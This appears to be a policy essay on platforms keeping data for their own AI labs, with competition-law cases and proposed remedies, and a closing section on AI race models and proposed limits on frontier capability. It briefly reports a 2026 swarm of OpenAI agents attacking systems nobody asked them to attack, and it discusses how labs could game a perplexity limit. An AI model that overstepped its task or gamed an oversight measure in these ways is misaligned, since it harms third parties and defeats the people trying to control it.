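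Their historical evidence is fairly persuasive. Google overtook Yahoo with far less data, and TikTok grew despite Instagram's much larger audience. By November 2024, 17 labs had models better than the original GPT-4, which had been far ahead of its rivals a little over a year earlier. Of the five labs with the highest-ranked models then, only Google and xAI were closely connected to a large consumer platform.

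Two of Abbott and Marar's arguments are weaker in the cases considered here. They say that data owners have an incentive to sell to large and small developers alike, but the worked example shows that this doesn't hold for an owner that also sells an assistant. They also say that anyone can scrape public posts on Facebook and Instagram, but platforms can put posts behind a login and sue companies that get past it, as X has done.

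Synthetic data, which developers generate with a model or a simulation, is a better reason for doubt, because it is cheap and a lab can tailor it to its next model's weaknesses. But the leading labs ban training on their models' outputs, so synthetic data is most useful to companies already near the front. Abbott and Marar also acknowledge research showing that models can get worse when developers train them repeatedly on generated text. And developers can't learn from generated text what happened an hour ago or whether a particular customer was satisfied with an answer.

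#### What the performance of the labs suggests

Anthropic owns no social network, video site or search engine, and neither did OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT. Besanson reports that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026. Google's decades of search logs didn't stop ChatGPT from growing that large. But Google has been catching up quickly, with the Gemini app growing from 450 million to 750 million monthly users during 2025. Google's control of Android, Chrome and Search may have helped at least as much as its data, because it can show Gemini to people who weren't looking for a chatbot.

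On 10 November 2026, Musk said that Grok 4.8, which xAI had not yet released, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to International Business Times UK. By then xAI had been able to use X's posts for years, while Anthropic had no comparable source of its own. Musk's admission counts against the idea that a large archive of posts gives a lab a decisive lead in general ability, but it is weak evidence about how well Grok answers questions about breaking news, where X's live posts matter most. Musk also expected Grok 5 to overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months, but if it did, the reason could be more computing power or better training methods rather than X's posts.

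A direct test of a data source's value would be to train the same model twice with the same computing power, once with the source and once without it. Outsiders can't do this for Grok or Gemini, because they don't know how much of the training data came from X or YouTube. Comparing whole companies is a poor substitute, since labs also differ in staff, methods and spending.

A simpler experiment is possible for live data. A researcher could give the same assistant access to X's posts on some days and not on others, and compare how many questions about current events it answered correctly. The difference would be a reasonable guide to the departure rate, and so to whether blocking a rival would be profitable.

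On present evidence, exclusive text archives seem to give a firm a modest advantage that rivals can overcome with money and good methods. Search logs and other usage records probably give a more lasting one, and live access can be decisive for questions that depend on it.

### Reddit, a seller without a lab

Reddit has the same kind of material as X but doesn't build frontier models. It licenses its posts to Google and OpenAI for training. AdExchanger's *Reddit's Full-Funnel Play Nets 74% Ad Revenue Growth* puts the Google deal at $60 million, the sum used in the worked example. Reddit spends very little on AI infrastructure. Its capital spending was about $2 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Particle.news' *Reddit Pushes Low-Capex AI Strategy After Q3 Beat*.

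The worked example comes out differently for Reddit because it has no frontier model for a blocked rival's subscribers to switch to, so the diversion ratio is close to zero. If Reddit blocked Google, it would lose the licence fee and gain almost nothing, however much Google needed the posts. Reddit gains from every additional buyer, while X has to weigh a buyer's money against the risk of strengthening a competitor to Grok. At a margin of $200 per subscriber, Grok would need about 300,000 extra subscribers to make up for refusing a licence worth $60 million a year.

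Licensing is still a small business. Reddit (2025) reported revenue of $585 million for the third quarter of 2025, including $549 million from advertising. The remaining $36 million, about 6 per cent of the total, was "other revenue", which includes data licensing. Other revenue grew by 7 per cent in a year, compared with 74 per cent for advertising. This slower growth could mean AI companies have enough alternatives to keep the price of data down, although multi-year deals with fixed fees would produce the same pattern. Either way, a platform that also owns an AI lab probably gives up fairly little by refusing to license its data.

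Reddit, like X, enforces its rules in court. Particle.news' *Reddit Tops Q3 Forecasts, Lifts Outlook as AI Ads Power Growth* reports that Reddit has sued the AI search company Perplexity and three others over alleged scraping, and a judge has let most of its case against SerpApi proceed. A seller like Reddit needs such lawsuits because developers have little reason to pay for posts they can copy for free. If Reddit wins, a rival developer can still buy the posts it was scraping, but one that loses to X can't do the same unless X chooses to sell.

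Reddit's incentives could change even if it never builds a frontier model. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, told investors in 2025 that AI search was "not a traffic driver today". If chatbots answer questions with Reddit's posts and people stop visiting the site, each licence will cost Reddit some of its advertising income. A fall of less than 3 per cent from the 2025 level of that income would cancel out the $60 million a year from Google. Because Reddit has its own assistant, Reddit Answers, it would then have a reason to keep its posts from other companies' assistants.

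## What competition law and its scholars say

A company can profit from exempting itself from its own rules without breaking any law. None of the AI disputes described so far has ended in a final ruling against a platform for exempting itself, so the best guide is a set of European cases about advertising, retail and search. American courts give an excluded rival much weaker grounds for a claim.

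### Apple's tracking prompt and the privacy defence

Since April 2021, Apple's App Tracking Transparency system has required iPhone apps to get users' permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. Apps ask through a pop-up that Apple largely writes. If the user agrees, Apple releases an identifier that lets advertisers recognise the phone from one app to the next. Apple told Reuters that it was "bound by the exact same requirements as all developers", according to Tsai (2026), in *UK App Tracking Transparency Lawsuit*.

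Apple is exempt because the definition of tracking covers only combining data across companies. For its own advertising, Apple combines data from the App Store, Apple accounts and connected devices. These all belong to Apple, so the strict rules never apply to it. In a preliminary assessment, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2025), added that users of outside apps could face up to four consent requests in a row, while users of Apple's own apps saw two at most. It also thought the pop-ups steered people in opposite directions. PPC Land (2026) reports that the pop-up for outside apps had a warning hand and the word "tracking", while the text on Apple's own was about personalised advertising.

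Apple said that the system protected privacy beyond what the law requires, which is a serious defence. Few people expect a puzzle game to pass their identity to companies they have never heard of. The German data-protection authorities welcomed the system and noted that some app publishers don't fully obey the law. Many users also seem to want it, since the average app had consent from only about 38 per cent of them in early 2026.

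Competition authorities in France, Italy and Germany accepted that Apple may protect its users more than the law requires, but objected to how it did so.

France fined Apple €150 million in March 2025. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Targeted advertising* explains that agreeing to Apple's pop-up didn't count as valid consent under French privacy law, so publishers had to show their own request too. Users could refuse tracking once but had to agree to it twice. For the first months Apple didn't ask the users of its own apps at all, and later it asked them once. The French privacy regulator, CNIL, told the competition authority that small changes to the pop-up would keep the protection and remove the duplicate request. That opinion badly damaged Apple's defence because it came from the regulator responsible for protecting privacy.

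The Italian Competition Authority (2025) fined Apple another €98.6 million that December, holding that a single request would have protected users equally well. Meta had made the complaint, and the same month the authority ordered Meta to suspend its own ban on rival assistants in WhatsApp. The authority took an unusual legal route against Apple. According to Portolano Cavallo's *Italian competition authority fines big tech €98.6 million for exploitative abuse*, it treated Apple's rules as unfair terms imposed on business customers, so it didn't have to prove that Apple had shut out competitors. A developer that depends on a dominant platform's API could try the same argument against a restriction on AI, but a lab that has never been the platform's customer probably couldn't.

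Germany settled its case against Apple with commitments that became binding in August 2026. Apple must drop the warning hand and the word "tracking" from its consent request, give publishers up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, and let them merge their own consent request with Apple's. An independent trustee will supervise the commitments for seven years. The Bundeskartellamt imposed no fine and made no finding of infringement, and Apple still says its rules were lawful. The Next Web's *Apple bows to Germany and rewrites its tracking-consent rules* reported that the changes cover almost all of the EU, but PPC Land, which goes through the terms in detail, reports that they apply only to users in Germany. ZAW (2026), on behalf of the complainants, wants the authority to judge the commitments by whether they end the self-preferencing, not by whether the pop-ups look better.

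None of these authorities abolished the prompt. A Paris judge refused to suspend it in January 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Can Still Offer a Key iPhone Privacy Feature in France* (2026). Apple has appealed against the French fine and faces a £2 billion claim in London on behalf of app developers.

An authority that followed these cases would probably accept the privacy aim behind an AI rule, then ask whether a milder rule would protect people equally well and whether the owner follows the same principle itself. X's training ban is weak on the second question, because X lets outside partners train on users' data unless the users object. Slack has a sounder reason for limiting message storage, though security standards for vendors would be milder. Much would depend on whether an expert body like CNIL said that the milder rule works. Without that, a court may be reluctant to second-guess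 a company's judgement about security.

### Amazon and its sellers' data

Amazon runs a marketplace for independent sellers and also sells goods there itself. According to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2022), the Commission reached the preliminary view in 2020 that Amazon was dominant in marketplace services in France and Germany, and that it used sellers' non-public data to guide its own retail decisions. When a seller took the risk of trying a new kind of product, Amazon could use the sales figures to decide whether to sell it too, but sellers had no comparable information about Amazon's business.

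The best defence of the practice is that shopkeepers have always watched what sells on their own shelves. The Commission never ruled on any defence, because in December 2022 it made Amazon's commitments binding without deciding whether Amazon had broken the law. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Antitrust*, which reproduces the announcement, neither Amazon's staff nor its automated tools may use sellers' non-public data for its retail business, whether it sells other companies' brands or its own. This commitment lasts five years, so it should expire around the end of 2027. If Amazon breaks it, the Commission can fine the company up to 10 per cent of its turnover without first proving an abuse.

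The Amazon case resembles that of a lab that trains on material from people who depend on its platform. The remedy restricted Amazon's own use of sellers' data instead of giving competitors access to it. That was sensible, because opening the data to every seller would have shown each one's figures to its rivals. Sharing a company's Slack messages, or the prompts that a software firm sends to a model, would cause the same problem. But Amazon's promise covers only its retail business, so whether it may train a shopping assistant on the data would depend on whether the assistant counts as part of that business.

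### Google Shopping

From 2008 Google displayed results from its own price-comparison service at or near the top of its search pages, later in boxes with pictures. Rival comparison sites appeared as plain links, which Google's algorithms tended to push down the page. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017. According to IRPA's *The Google Shopping case and the favourable treatment by a dominant undertaking*, the Commission found that the abuse was the combination of promoting Google's service and demoting its rivals, not either practice alone. Google's service gained much more traffic, while rivals suffered sudden, severe losses from which none fully recovered.

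Google's main legal argument was that its rivals were in effect demanding access to the boxes, so the strict *Bronner* test should apply, which requires proof that the boxes were indispensable. The Court of Justice disagreed in September 2024. It saw the case as one of unequal treatment on pages where the rivals already appeared. It also held that the Commission did not have to prove that the conduct could exclude a rival as efficient as Google. A lower court had already held that Google had no objective justification for its conduct, and Google did not challenge that finding on appeal.

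The Court of Justice of the European Union stressed in *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024) that a dominant company doesn't, as a general rule, break the law just by treating its own products better than its rivals'. The treatment is abusive only if the market and the circumstances make it so. *Discriminatory Leveraging Plus*, a scholarly reading of the case, concludes that self-preferencing is now an abuse in its own right, but only where the company both favours itself and demotes competitors, and this has at least potential effects on competition.

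A lab that challenged YouTube's training ban could cite this case to argue that Google discriminates by letting outsiders watch and embed the videos while reserving training for itself. Google would reply that the lab wants copies of the library, which is a demand for access, and that *Bronner* therefore applies. I think Google would have the stronger argument against a lab that has never had the videos. A developer who already uses a platform's API is closer to the comparison sites, and the Commission's WhatsApp decision has since strengthened that developer's position.

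### The July 2026 decision on Google's ranking

The Shopping case took 15 years from the first complaint to the final judgment. The Digital Markets Act, partly a response to such delays, bars gatekeepers from ranking their own services above similar ones. The Commission opened an investigation of Google under that rule in March 2024. In July 2026 it fined the company €460 million, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The €890 million includes a separate fine over Google's app store.

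Google gave its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results more prominence than competing ones. The European Commission's decision in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) also covers maps, translation and games. People who searched for solitaire, for example, got Google's own version, playable on the results page.

PPC Land sets out the Commission's test:

1. Google offers a service that is distinct from its search engine and appears with the search results.
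2. Other companies offer similar services that also appear there.
3. Google treats its own service more favourably.

Google argued that the law lets a search engine answer in any format, including direct answers, so its units were simply search results. The Commission accepted the point about format but held that a unit goes beyond searching the web if people can use it to filter and compare offers with a view to buying, or if Google fills it from a pre-selected group of suppliers. Google also argued that a rival service is "similar" only if users see it as a substitute, but the Commission required only similar tasks and functions. Google said nobody had proved any harm, and the Commission answered that the DMA doesn't require it to prove harm.

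Google has made a better argument in public. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, told Fortune (2026) that the law forces the company to strip out features Europeans love, such as instant prices. The Commission let Google choose between giving rivals equal prominence and removing its own features, so users could lose something useful, though that would be partly Google's choice.

The fine is about 0.13 per cent of the annual turnover of Google's parent company, so the order to change matters more. Private claims may cost Google more than the fine. PPC Land reports that Klarna Technologies won a damages case against Google in Stockholm, worth about £950 million, over comparison shopping.

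The decision doesn't cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, which Google and the Commission are still discussing. PPC Land thinks the decision's reasoning could serve as a template for them, but I am less sure. AI Overviews draw on pages from the open web, so the argument about pre-selected suppliers doesn't fit them well, and a Frankfurt court has already taken a narrow view of what counts as a separate product. AI Mode may be easier to class as a distinct service when people use it to draft or plan something. In any case, the rule covers ranking, indexing and crawling, so it wouldn't open YouTube's library to anyone who wants to train on it.

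### Why American law is harder to use

*Aspen Skiing* (1985) is the main exception to a monopolist's freedom under American law to choose its customers. As the US Department of Justice recounts, a company that ran three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, ended a joint ticket it had sold for years with the owner of the fourth. It then refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at the full retail price. The Supreme Court took this willingness to give up profitable sales as a sign that the company was trying to weaken a competitor.

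The US Supreme Court (2004) narrowed that exception in *Trinko*. Verizon owned local telephone networks that a 1996 law required it to share with rivals, and a customer of one rival complained that it was sharing them poorly. The Court ruled for Verizon and described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. According to Mondaq, nobody had alleged that Verizon once dealt with its rivals voluntarily, or that it refused them something it already sold to others at retail. The Court also worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and that judges would have to set prices and terms.

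Rivals used to have another argument, the essential facilities doctrine, which requires a monopolist to share something it controls if competitors need it and can't reasonably duplicate it, where sharing is practical. Lower courts developed the doctrine, but the Supreme Court has never endorsed it. In *Trinko* the Court said the doctrine had no place where a regulator could already compel access. No American law compels platforms to share posts or videos, so that reason wouldn't help X or Google. But *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024), a critical article, notes that the Court also cast doubt on whether the doctrine survives, and few plaintiffs would want to rest a case on it.

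#### A platform that closes data it once left open

Suppose a platform sold its posts through an API for years, with AI companies among the buyers, and then launched a chatbot and banned training. An AI company that sued would have the prior dealing that Verizon's critics lacked. It would still face several problems:

- It must show that the platform has monopoly power in a properly defined market. For old public posts, that would probably end the case.
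- It must show that the platform gave up profit. This is straightforward if the platform cancelled a $60 million licence. It is hard if access was free, as it was for assistants on WhatsApp just before Meta's ban.
- It must show that the platform still sells the same thing to others. X sells posts for use in dashboards, but it could say that a training licence is a different product.
- It must answer the platform's business reasons, such as server costs or privacy.

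Oddly, Meta's past openness counted against it in Europe, but the point about profit means free access would make the same conduct easier to defend in an American court. A platform that banned AI training from the beginning would be safer still, because it would have no earlier arrangement to break.

Collins (2014), in teaching notes for a Yale course, lists a discriminatory refusal to deal as "perhaps" a further exception, based on *Otter Tail* (1973). In that case, a power company refused to supply towns that wanted to run their own electricity systems, although no engineering problem prevented it from supplying them. A lab would argue that X also has no technical reason to supply one developer and not another.

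#### Avoiding the label

Because a refusal to deal is hard to challenge, plaintiffs try to describe the conduct as something else. The magazine publisher Penske Media has sued Google over AI Overviews, alleging that Google forces publishers to supply content for AI answers in return for search traffic. Google replied that this was a lawful "refusal to deal" on the publisher's preferred terms, according to *Google Moves To Toss Penske Media's AI Overview Suit* (Varona, 2026). Penske Media (2026) answered that the doctrine doesn't apply and that its claim concerns coercive reciprocal dealing, where a company uses its power as a seller to extract something from its customers.

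In March 2026 Judge Amit Mehta dismissed a related suit by local newspaper owners, partly because they hadn't plausibly alleged that Google had monopoly power in online news (Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026)). They also alleged tying, which means making customers buy one product to get another. Press Gazette reports that Mehta thought the arrangement looked more like "a sale of one product conditioned on the reciprocal supply of another", and therefore rejected their tying claim. But Penske alleges something close to that arrangement, so the ruling may hurt its case less than the dismissal suggests.

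American courts can still order a company to share with rivals, but usually as a remedy for some other violation. Judge Mehta could order Google to share search data only because he had already found its distribution contracts illegal.

### The case for new rules

Because the existing law reaches so few asymmetric terms, several scholars want rules that apply before anyone proves an abuse.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, made the best-known case for barring dominant platforms from competing with the businesses that depend on them in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019). She argued that such competition creates a conflict of interest, and that lawmakers should remove the conflict instead of policing its results. One precedent dates from 1906, when Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because a railway that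 also sold coal could favour its own over another mine's. Khan also thought a ban on owning both businesses would be easier to enforce than a duty to treat everyone fairly, which requires a regulator to examine thousands of small decisions.

The enforcement argument for separation is strong here because outsiders can't see how a lab allocates its computing power or how much of Grok came from X's posts, but they can see whether one company owns both businesses. The main objection is that separation also removes any benefits of common ownership. A lab that couldn't sell its own coding tool would lose the feedback that improves its model and a source of money for the next one.

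Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, propose barring foundation model providers from discriminating unreasonably in price, speed or quality between similarly placed customers, counting the providers' own products as customers. Their proposal would not break up the companies. They attach sample legislation. The idea comes from net neutrality, the principle that a broadband company shouldn't slow down some websites to favour others.

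Their main example is Anthropic's decision to cut off Windsurf, but they worry just as much about quieter methods, such as slower service. They also point to investments such as the stake OpenAI's start-up fund holds in Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers. That stake gives OpenAI a reason to serve Harvey better than Harvey's competitors. The rule would still let a provider refuse criminals or slow down spammers.

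Critics say leadership in AI changes too often for anyone to abuse it. Ramzanali and Rajan respond with the idea of a "serial monopoly", in which one lab after another is dominant for a few months. A start-up that loses access to the best model for those months may not survive until the next change. In Ramzanali and Rajan's figures, OpenAI's share of business spending on models fell from about half at the end of 2023 to 27 per cent in 2025, which looks like vigorous competition, but the three largest labs still had most of the market.

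The principle might also reach further than its sponsors intend. A lab that trains on its own model's outputs but forbids customers to do so treats itself better than them, so on a literal reading its ban on distillation would be discrimination. Legislators would have to decide whether a customer building a rival model is "similarly placed" to the lab.

Duties to share data are narrower. In a 2019 report for the Commission, *Competition Policy for the Digital Era*, Jacques Crémer, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and Heike Schweitzer were fairly open to requiring access for companies that serve a platform's own customers. They were much more doubtful about companies that want the data to train algorithms for unrelated purposes. That distinction is sound, and it would favour Glean, whose customers want to search their own Slack messages, over a lab that wants everyone's posts for pretraining. Privacy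 also favours Glean, because its customers own the messages and have agreed to their use.

### The sceptics

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026) that regulators are trying to punish offences before they happen. Barnett argues that leaders in digital markets fall quickly, as Nokia, BlackBerry and Palm did after the iPhone and Android arrived, and that platforms have given people better products at lower prices. Barnett also thinks the deals between big technology companies and independent AI labs mostly divide the work sensibly. The big companies supply money and computing power, the labs supply ideas, and labs usually have more than one such partner.

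Barnett is persuasive about partnerships, but they are easier to defend because both sides chose them, whereas Slack imposed its new terms on Glean. The history of mobile phones is also mixed evidence, since Apple and Google displaced Nokia but have shared the market ever since.

Barnett sees weak copyright as the more likely market failure in AI and wants stronger enforcement so that authors are paid. This could worsen the asymmetry between platforms and rival labs. YouTube and X get a licence to train on every upload, so stricter copyright would barely restrict their use of that content, while rival labs would have to buy permission from people they can barely reach. Authors would also need some protection against the platforms' licence terms.

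The International Center for Law and Economics, an American research group that is generally wary of antitrust intervention, doubts that data gives platforms much power. *From Data Myths to Data Reality* (2024), written for the center by Dirk Auer and Geoffrey Manne, argues that regulators had long warned that companies with the most data would dominate whatever came next, yet OpenAI launched the leading chatbot without a search engine or a social network. The argument is much weaker for live access and feedback than for text archives.

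Sceptics also fear that forced sharing will discourage investment. How serious this concern is depends on who made the input. It is strongest for model outputs, which wouldn't exist without the lab's spending. It is weaker for search logs, which are a by-product of a business Google would run anyway, and weakest for social media posts. X pays for servers and moderation, but its users write for free and would presumably continue if a second lab could train on their posts.

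### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What the owner must do | Nearest example | What the regulator must keep checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal terms | Follow the rule it sets for others | The 2026 ranking decision | Whether the treatment is really equal |
| Priced access | Supply rivals at a fair price | Google's search data in the EU | Price, quality and delay |
| Separation | Give up one of the two businesses | The 1906 railway law | Very little after the split |
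| Disclosure | Publish its own uses of the input | The UK order on Google's AI features, in part | Whether the reports are accurate |
| No action | Nothing | Most platforms today | Nothing |

An owner with a duty to offer rivals equal terms can comply by closing the input to everyone, itself included. Suppose that X's posts are worth $50 million a year to Grok, and that letting rivals train on them would cost X $90 million in lost subscribers and bring in $20 million in fees. Opening the posts would leave X $20 million worse off than if nobody used them, so it would stop training on them. If the posts were worth $100 million to Grok, X would open them. The duty therefore tends to open the inputs that the owner values most and close the rest. Users who don't want anyone to train on their posts might welcome the closure, but rivals would gain only from competing with a slightly weaker Grok.

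A platform can also comply only on paper by charging every lab $60 million, including its own. Its own lab's payment stays within the group, while rivals bear a real expense. Apple's definition of tracking is a subtler example, since a rule can apply to every company and still describe only what other companies do.

Priced access avoids the closure, because the owner must supply the input whether or not it uses the input itself. But the terms are hard to set. Too high a price works as a ban, as Meta's fee for assistants nearly did, and too low a price gives the owner no reason to deliver good data on time. The biggest rivals also benefit most, because they can use the most data. If the input is personal data, the remedy spreads it to more companies, and the people it came from get no say unless the regulator gives them one.

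Separation removes the motive to favour an in-house lab, but an independent platform can still sell to only one buyer. If a court split X from xAI, X could sign an exclusive licence with xAI the next day, leaving every other lab no better off. The split would therefore need a ban on exclusive deals. American judges are reluctant to order breakups even after finding a monopoly. Judge Mehta declined to break up Google in 2025 partly because AI rivals were emerging, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025). In September 2026 another court refused to split Google's advertising business, according to AppleInsider's *Google dodges breakup in DOJ ad monopoly case* (2026).

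Disclosure would take little effort, and it would help most where a platform doesn't say that it exempts itself from its own ban. Customers could see whether the platform trains on data it denies to others, and a regulator would have a starting point for an inquiry. But an owner can disclose the exemption and still keep it. X's guidelines already state that its training ban doesn't apply to Grok, and knowing this doesn't help rivals.

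Regulators can reasonably do nothing when an input has good substitutes, as most public text probably does. Doing nothing is a bad choice when the harm from delay can't be undone, as for a start-up built around WhatsApp. A mistaken intervention also does harm, but a regulator can usually reverse it by lifting the order, unless rivals have already trained on the data.

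## Effects on safety cooperation among labs

Competition law generally treats rivalry between AI labs as good, but many people who work on AI safety fear that it makes labs careless. They want labs to share findings, admit outside inspectors and agree on limits. A rule that bars rivals from an input could make AI development less safe by damaging relations between labs, or safer by slowing some of them down.

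Two links between control of inputs and safety work are well documented. Labs withhold safety evidence because competitors could use it, and companies' terms expose outside researchers to account closures and lawsuits. Two other links are inferences. The first is that data bans affect how recklessly labs race, which is an inference because the standard racing model doesn't include data as a factor. The second is that labs distrust safety proposals from a company that exempts itself from its own rules. Critics have said something similar about Anthropic, but that doesn't show that rival labs agree.

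### Why a bigger lead can make a lab more careful

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the best-known model of an AI race, which a journal published in 2016. It works as follows:

1. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
2. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
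3. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
4. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival's AI works. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team wins, and

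leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

The lead is the gap in capability between the first team and the second, so the formula holds for any number of teams.

If enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.4. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the second team could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.4, which would be worth almost 0.4 to that team. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the second team would overtake. When the leader's safety level is 0.4, overtaking and letting the leader win are both worth about 0.2, so the second team has no reason to take the extra risk. If the lead grows to 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8 without being overtaken.

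This cuts against the usual complaint about exclusive inputs, because an unfair advantage can slow a race. Applying the model to data is an inference, and the result depends on who gets the advantage and how the others react:

| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any ban | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| The leader keeps useful data to itself | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The same ban makes rivals twice as hostile | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
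| The second team keeps useful data to itself | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

X's training ban resembles the case in the last row, since Musk has admitted that Grok trails Anthropic's Claude. If X's posts help Grok at all, keeping them from other labs shortens the leader's lead, though probably not by much. The labs' bans on distillation matter more, because in this model a lab that its rivals can't copy cheaply has a longer lead and can be more cautious. That is a better safety argument for those bans than Anthropic's point that copied models lose their safeguards.

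### What teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that knowledge tends to raise the danger. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% |
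| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A lab today has a fair idea of its own capability, so publishing its figures moves the industry from the second row towards the third, which makes it a little safer. But if capability can range up to 2, skimping on safety gains a team relatively less, and the two-team figures become 19 per cent with private knowledge and 23 per cent with public knowledge. Publishing then makes the industry slightly less safe. A weak team that knows only its own capability takes risks because it assumes others are ahead. When teams can see each other's capability, a team takes risks if a rival is close behind.

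In the table, the danger also grows with the number of teams. A ban that drove three of five labs out of the race would reduce the risk in every row, so a competition policy that protected those labs could make the race less safe.

### Limits of the model and later work

The model assumes that one AI decides everything and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, AI models that are not clearly ahead also cause harm. In summer 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The model also lets a team use a spare lead only for caution, while a real company could use it to make a profit or get further ahead. Armstrong and colleagues list other simplifications, such as equal enmity between all teams and perfect knowledge of capabilities. Capability is also fixed in the model, so the leader can't speed up the others. Dario Amodei,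 Anthropic's chief executive, admits that in reality being ahead "also accelerates the field".

*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race of many rounds instead of a single choice. Following safety procedures takes extra resources and slows a developer down. If a safe developer needs twelve rounds to finish, an unsafe one that moves 1.5 times as fast needs eight. The number of rounds matters because developers should behave differently depending on whether an AI breakthrough is near or far off. The model assumes that only the unsafe developer bears the risk, which fits a product recall better than a catastrophe that would also harm others.

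The 2026 paper *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development was faster and brought higher immediate payoffs, but it accumulated a risk to the player's own outcome of up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Unsafe choices depended partly on early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind, not just on appetite for risk. The study supports the idea that competitive pressure causes carelessness, though volunteers in a game have much less at stake than a lab and no safety staff to restrain them.

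The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that a data ban would reduce risk-taking in a race. Its results suggest that people who fear falling behind take more risks, and a ban that lengthens the leader's lead puts everyone else further behind. Their extra risk-taking hardly matters in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because a team that loses can't cause a disaster.

Other writers reject the premise that racing is rational. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the benefits of winning are overestimated and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. They describe the usual view, which is mainly about rival states, as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks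 harder.

### Whether labs accept a limit that a rival proposes

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on labs to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and could outrun people's ability to control it. The plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
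2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed the same day. They agreed to a general aim, which required little of them.

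OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Downes (2026), writing under the same title, quotes their second principle, that labs must show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. Downes, who writes about education technology, thought this was a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

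OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity as the measure, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. At each point in a test text, the model assigns a probability to the word or part of a word that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln(probability), and the perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. At 0.5, the loss is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction and generally a more capable model.

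Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but objected to using it as a limit:

1. It misses much of what makes models capable. Labs improve a model greatly after pretraining through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever works.
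2. Labs can easily game it.
3. A limit on loss would push labs to rely more on reinforcement learning.

Strong evidence supports the first objection. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. A limit on loss would not have distinguished between them. Lorica also cites a warning from Anthropic that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems, so the limit could steer labs towards the riskier method.

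The forecasters Larsen, Lifland and Westover independently reached the second objection in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). They note that a lab could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, and that such a model would presumably do badly on ordinary text. They still think a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing, though weaker than other proposals. They add that Pachocki had already named several problems, including that labs are hard to compare and that the limit does not account for progress outside pretraining.

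Anthropic therefore didn't accept OpenAI's limit as written, but its objections look like honest technical ones, since outsiders with no model to sell raised some of them too. Both labs also gave a competitor useful information, which is better evidence of trust than the statements of support in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki as saying that OpenAI's figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Kaplan answered by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures.

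Any single limit would still suit some labs better than others. By inference from the racing model, a limit that stops only the leader could be harmful. The leader would wait at the threshold while the second lab caught up, shrinking a lead of 0.4 towards zero. The limit helps only if the second lab also stops there, and the leader has to believe that it will. Amodei's first step matters most because that belief depends on checking. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

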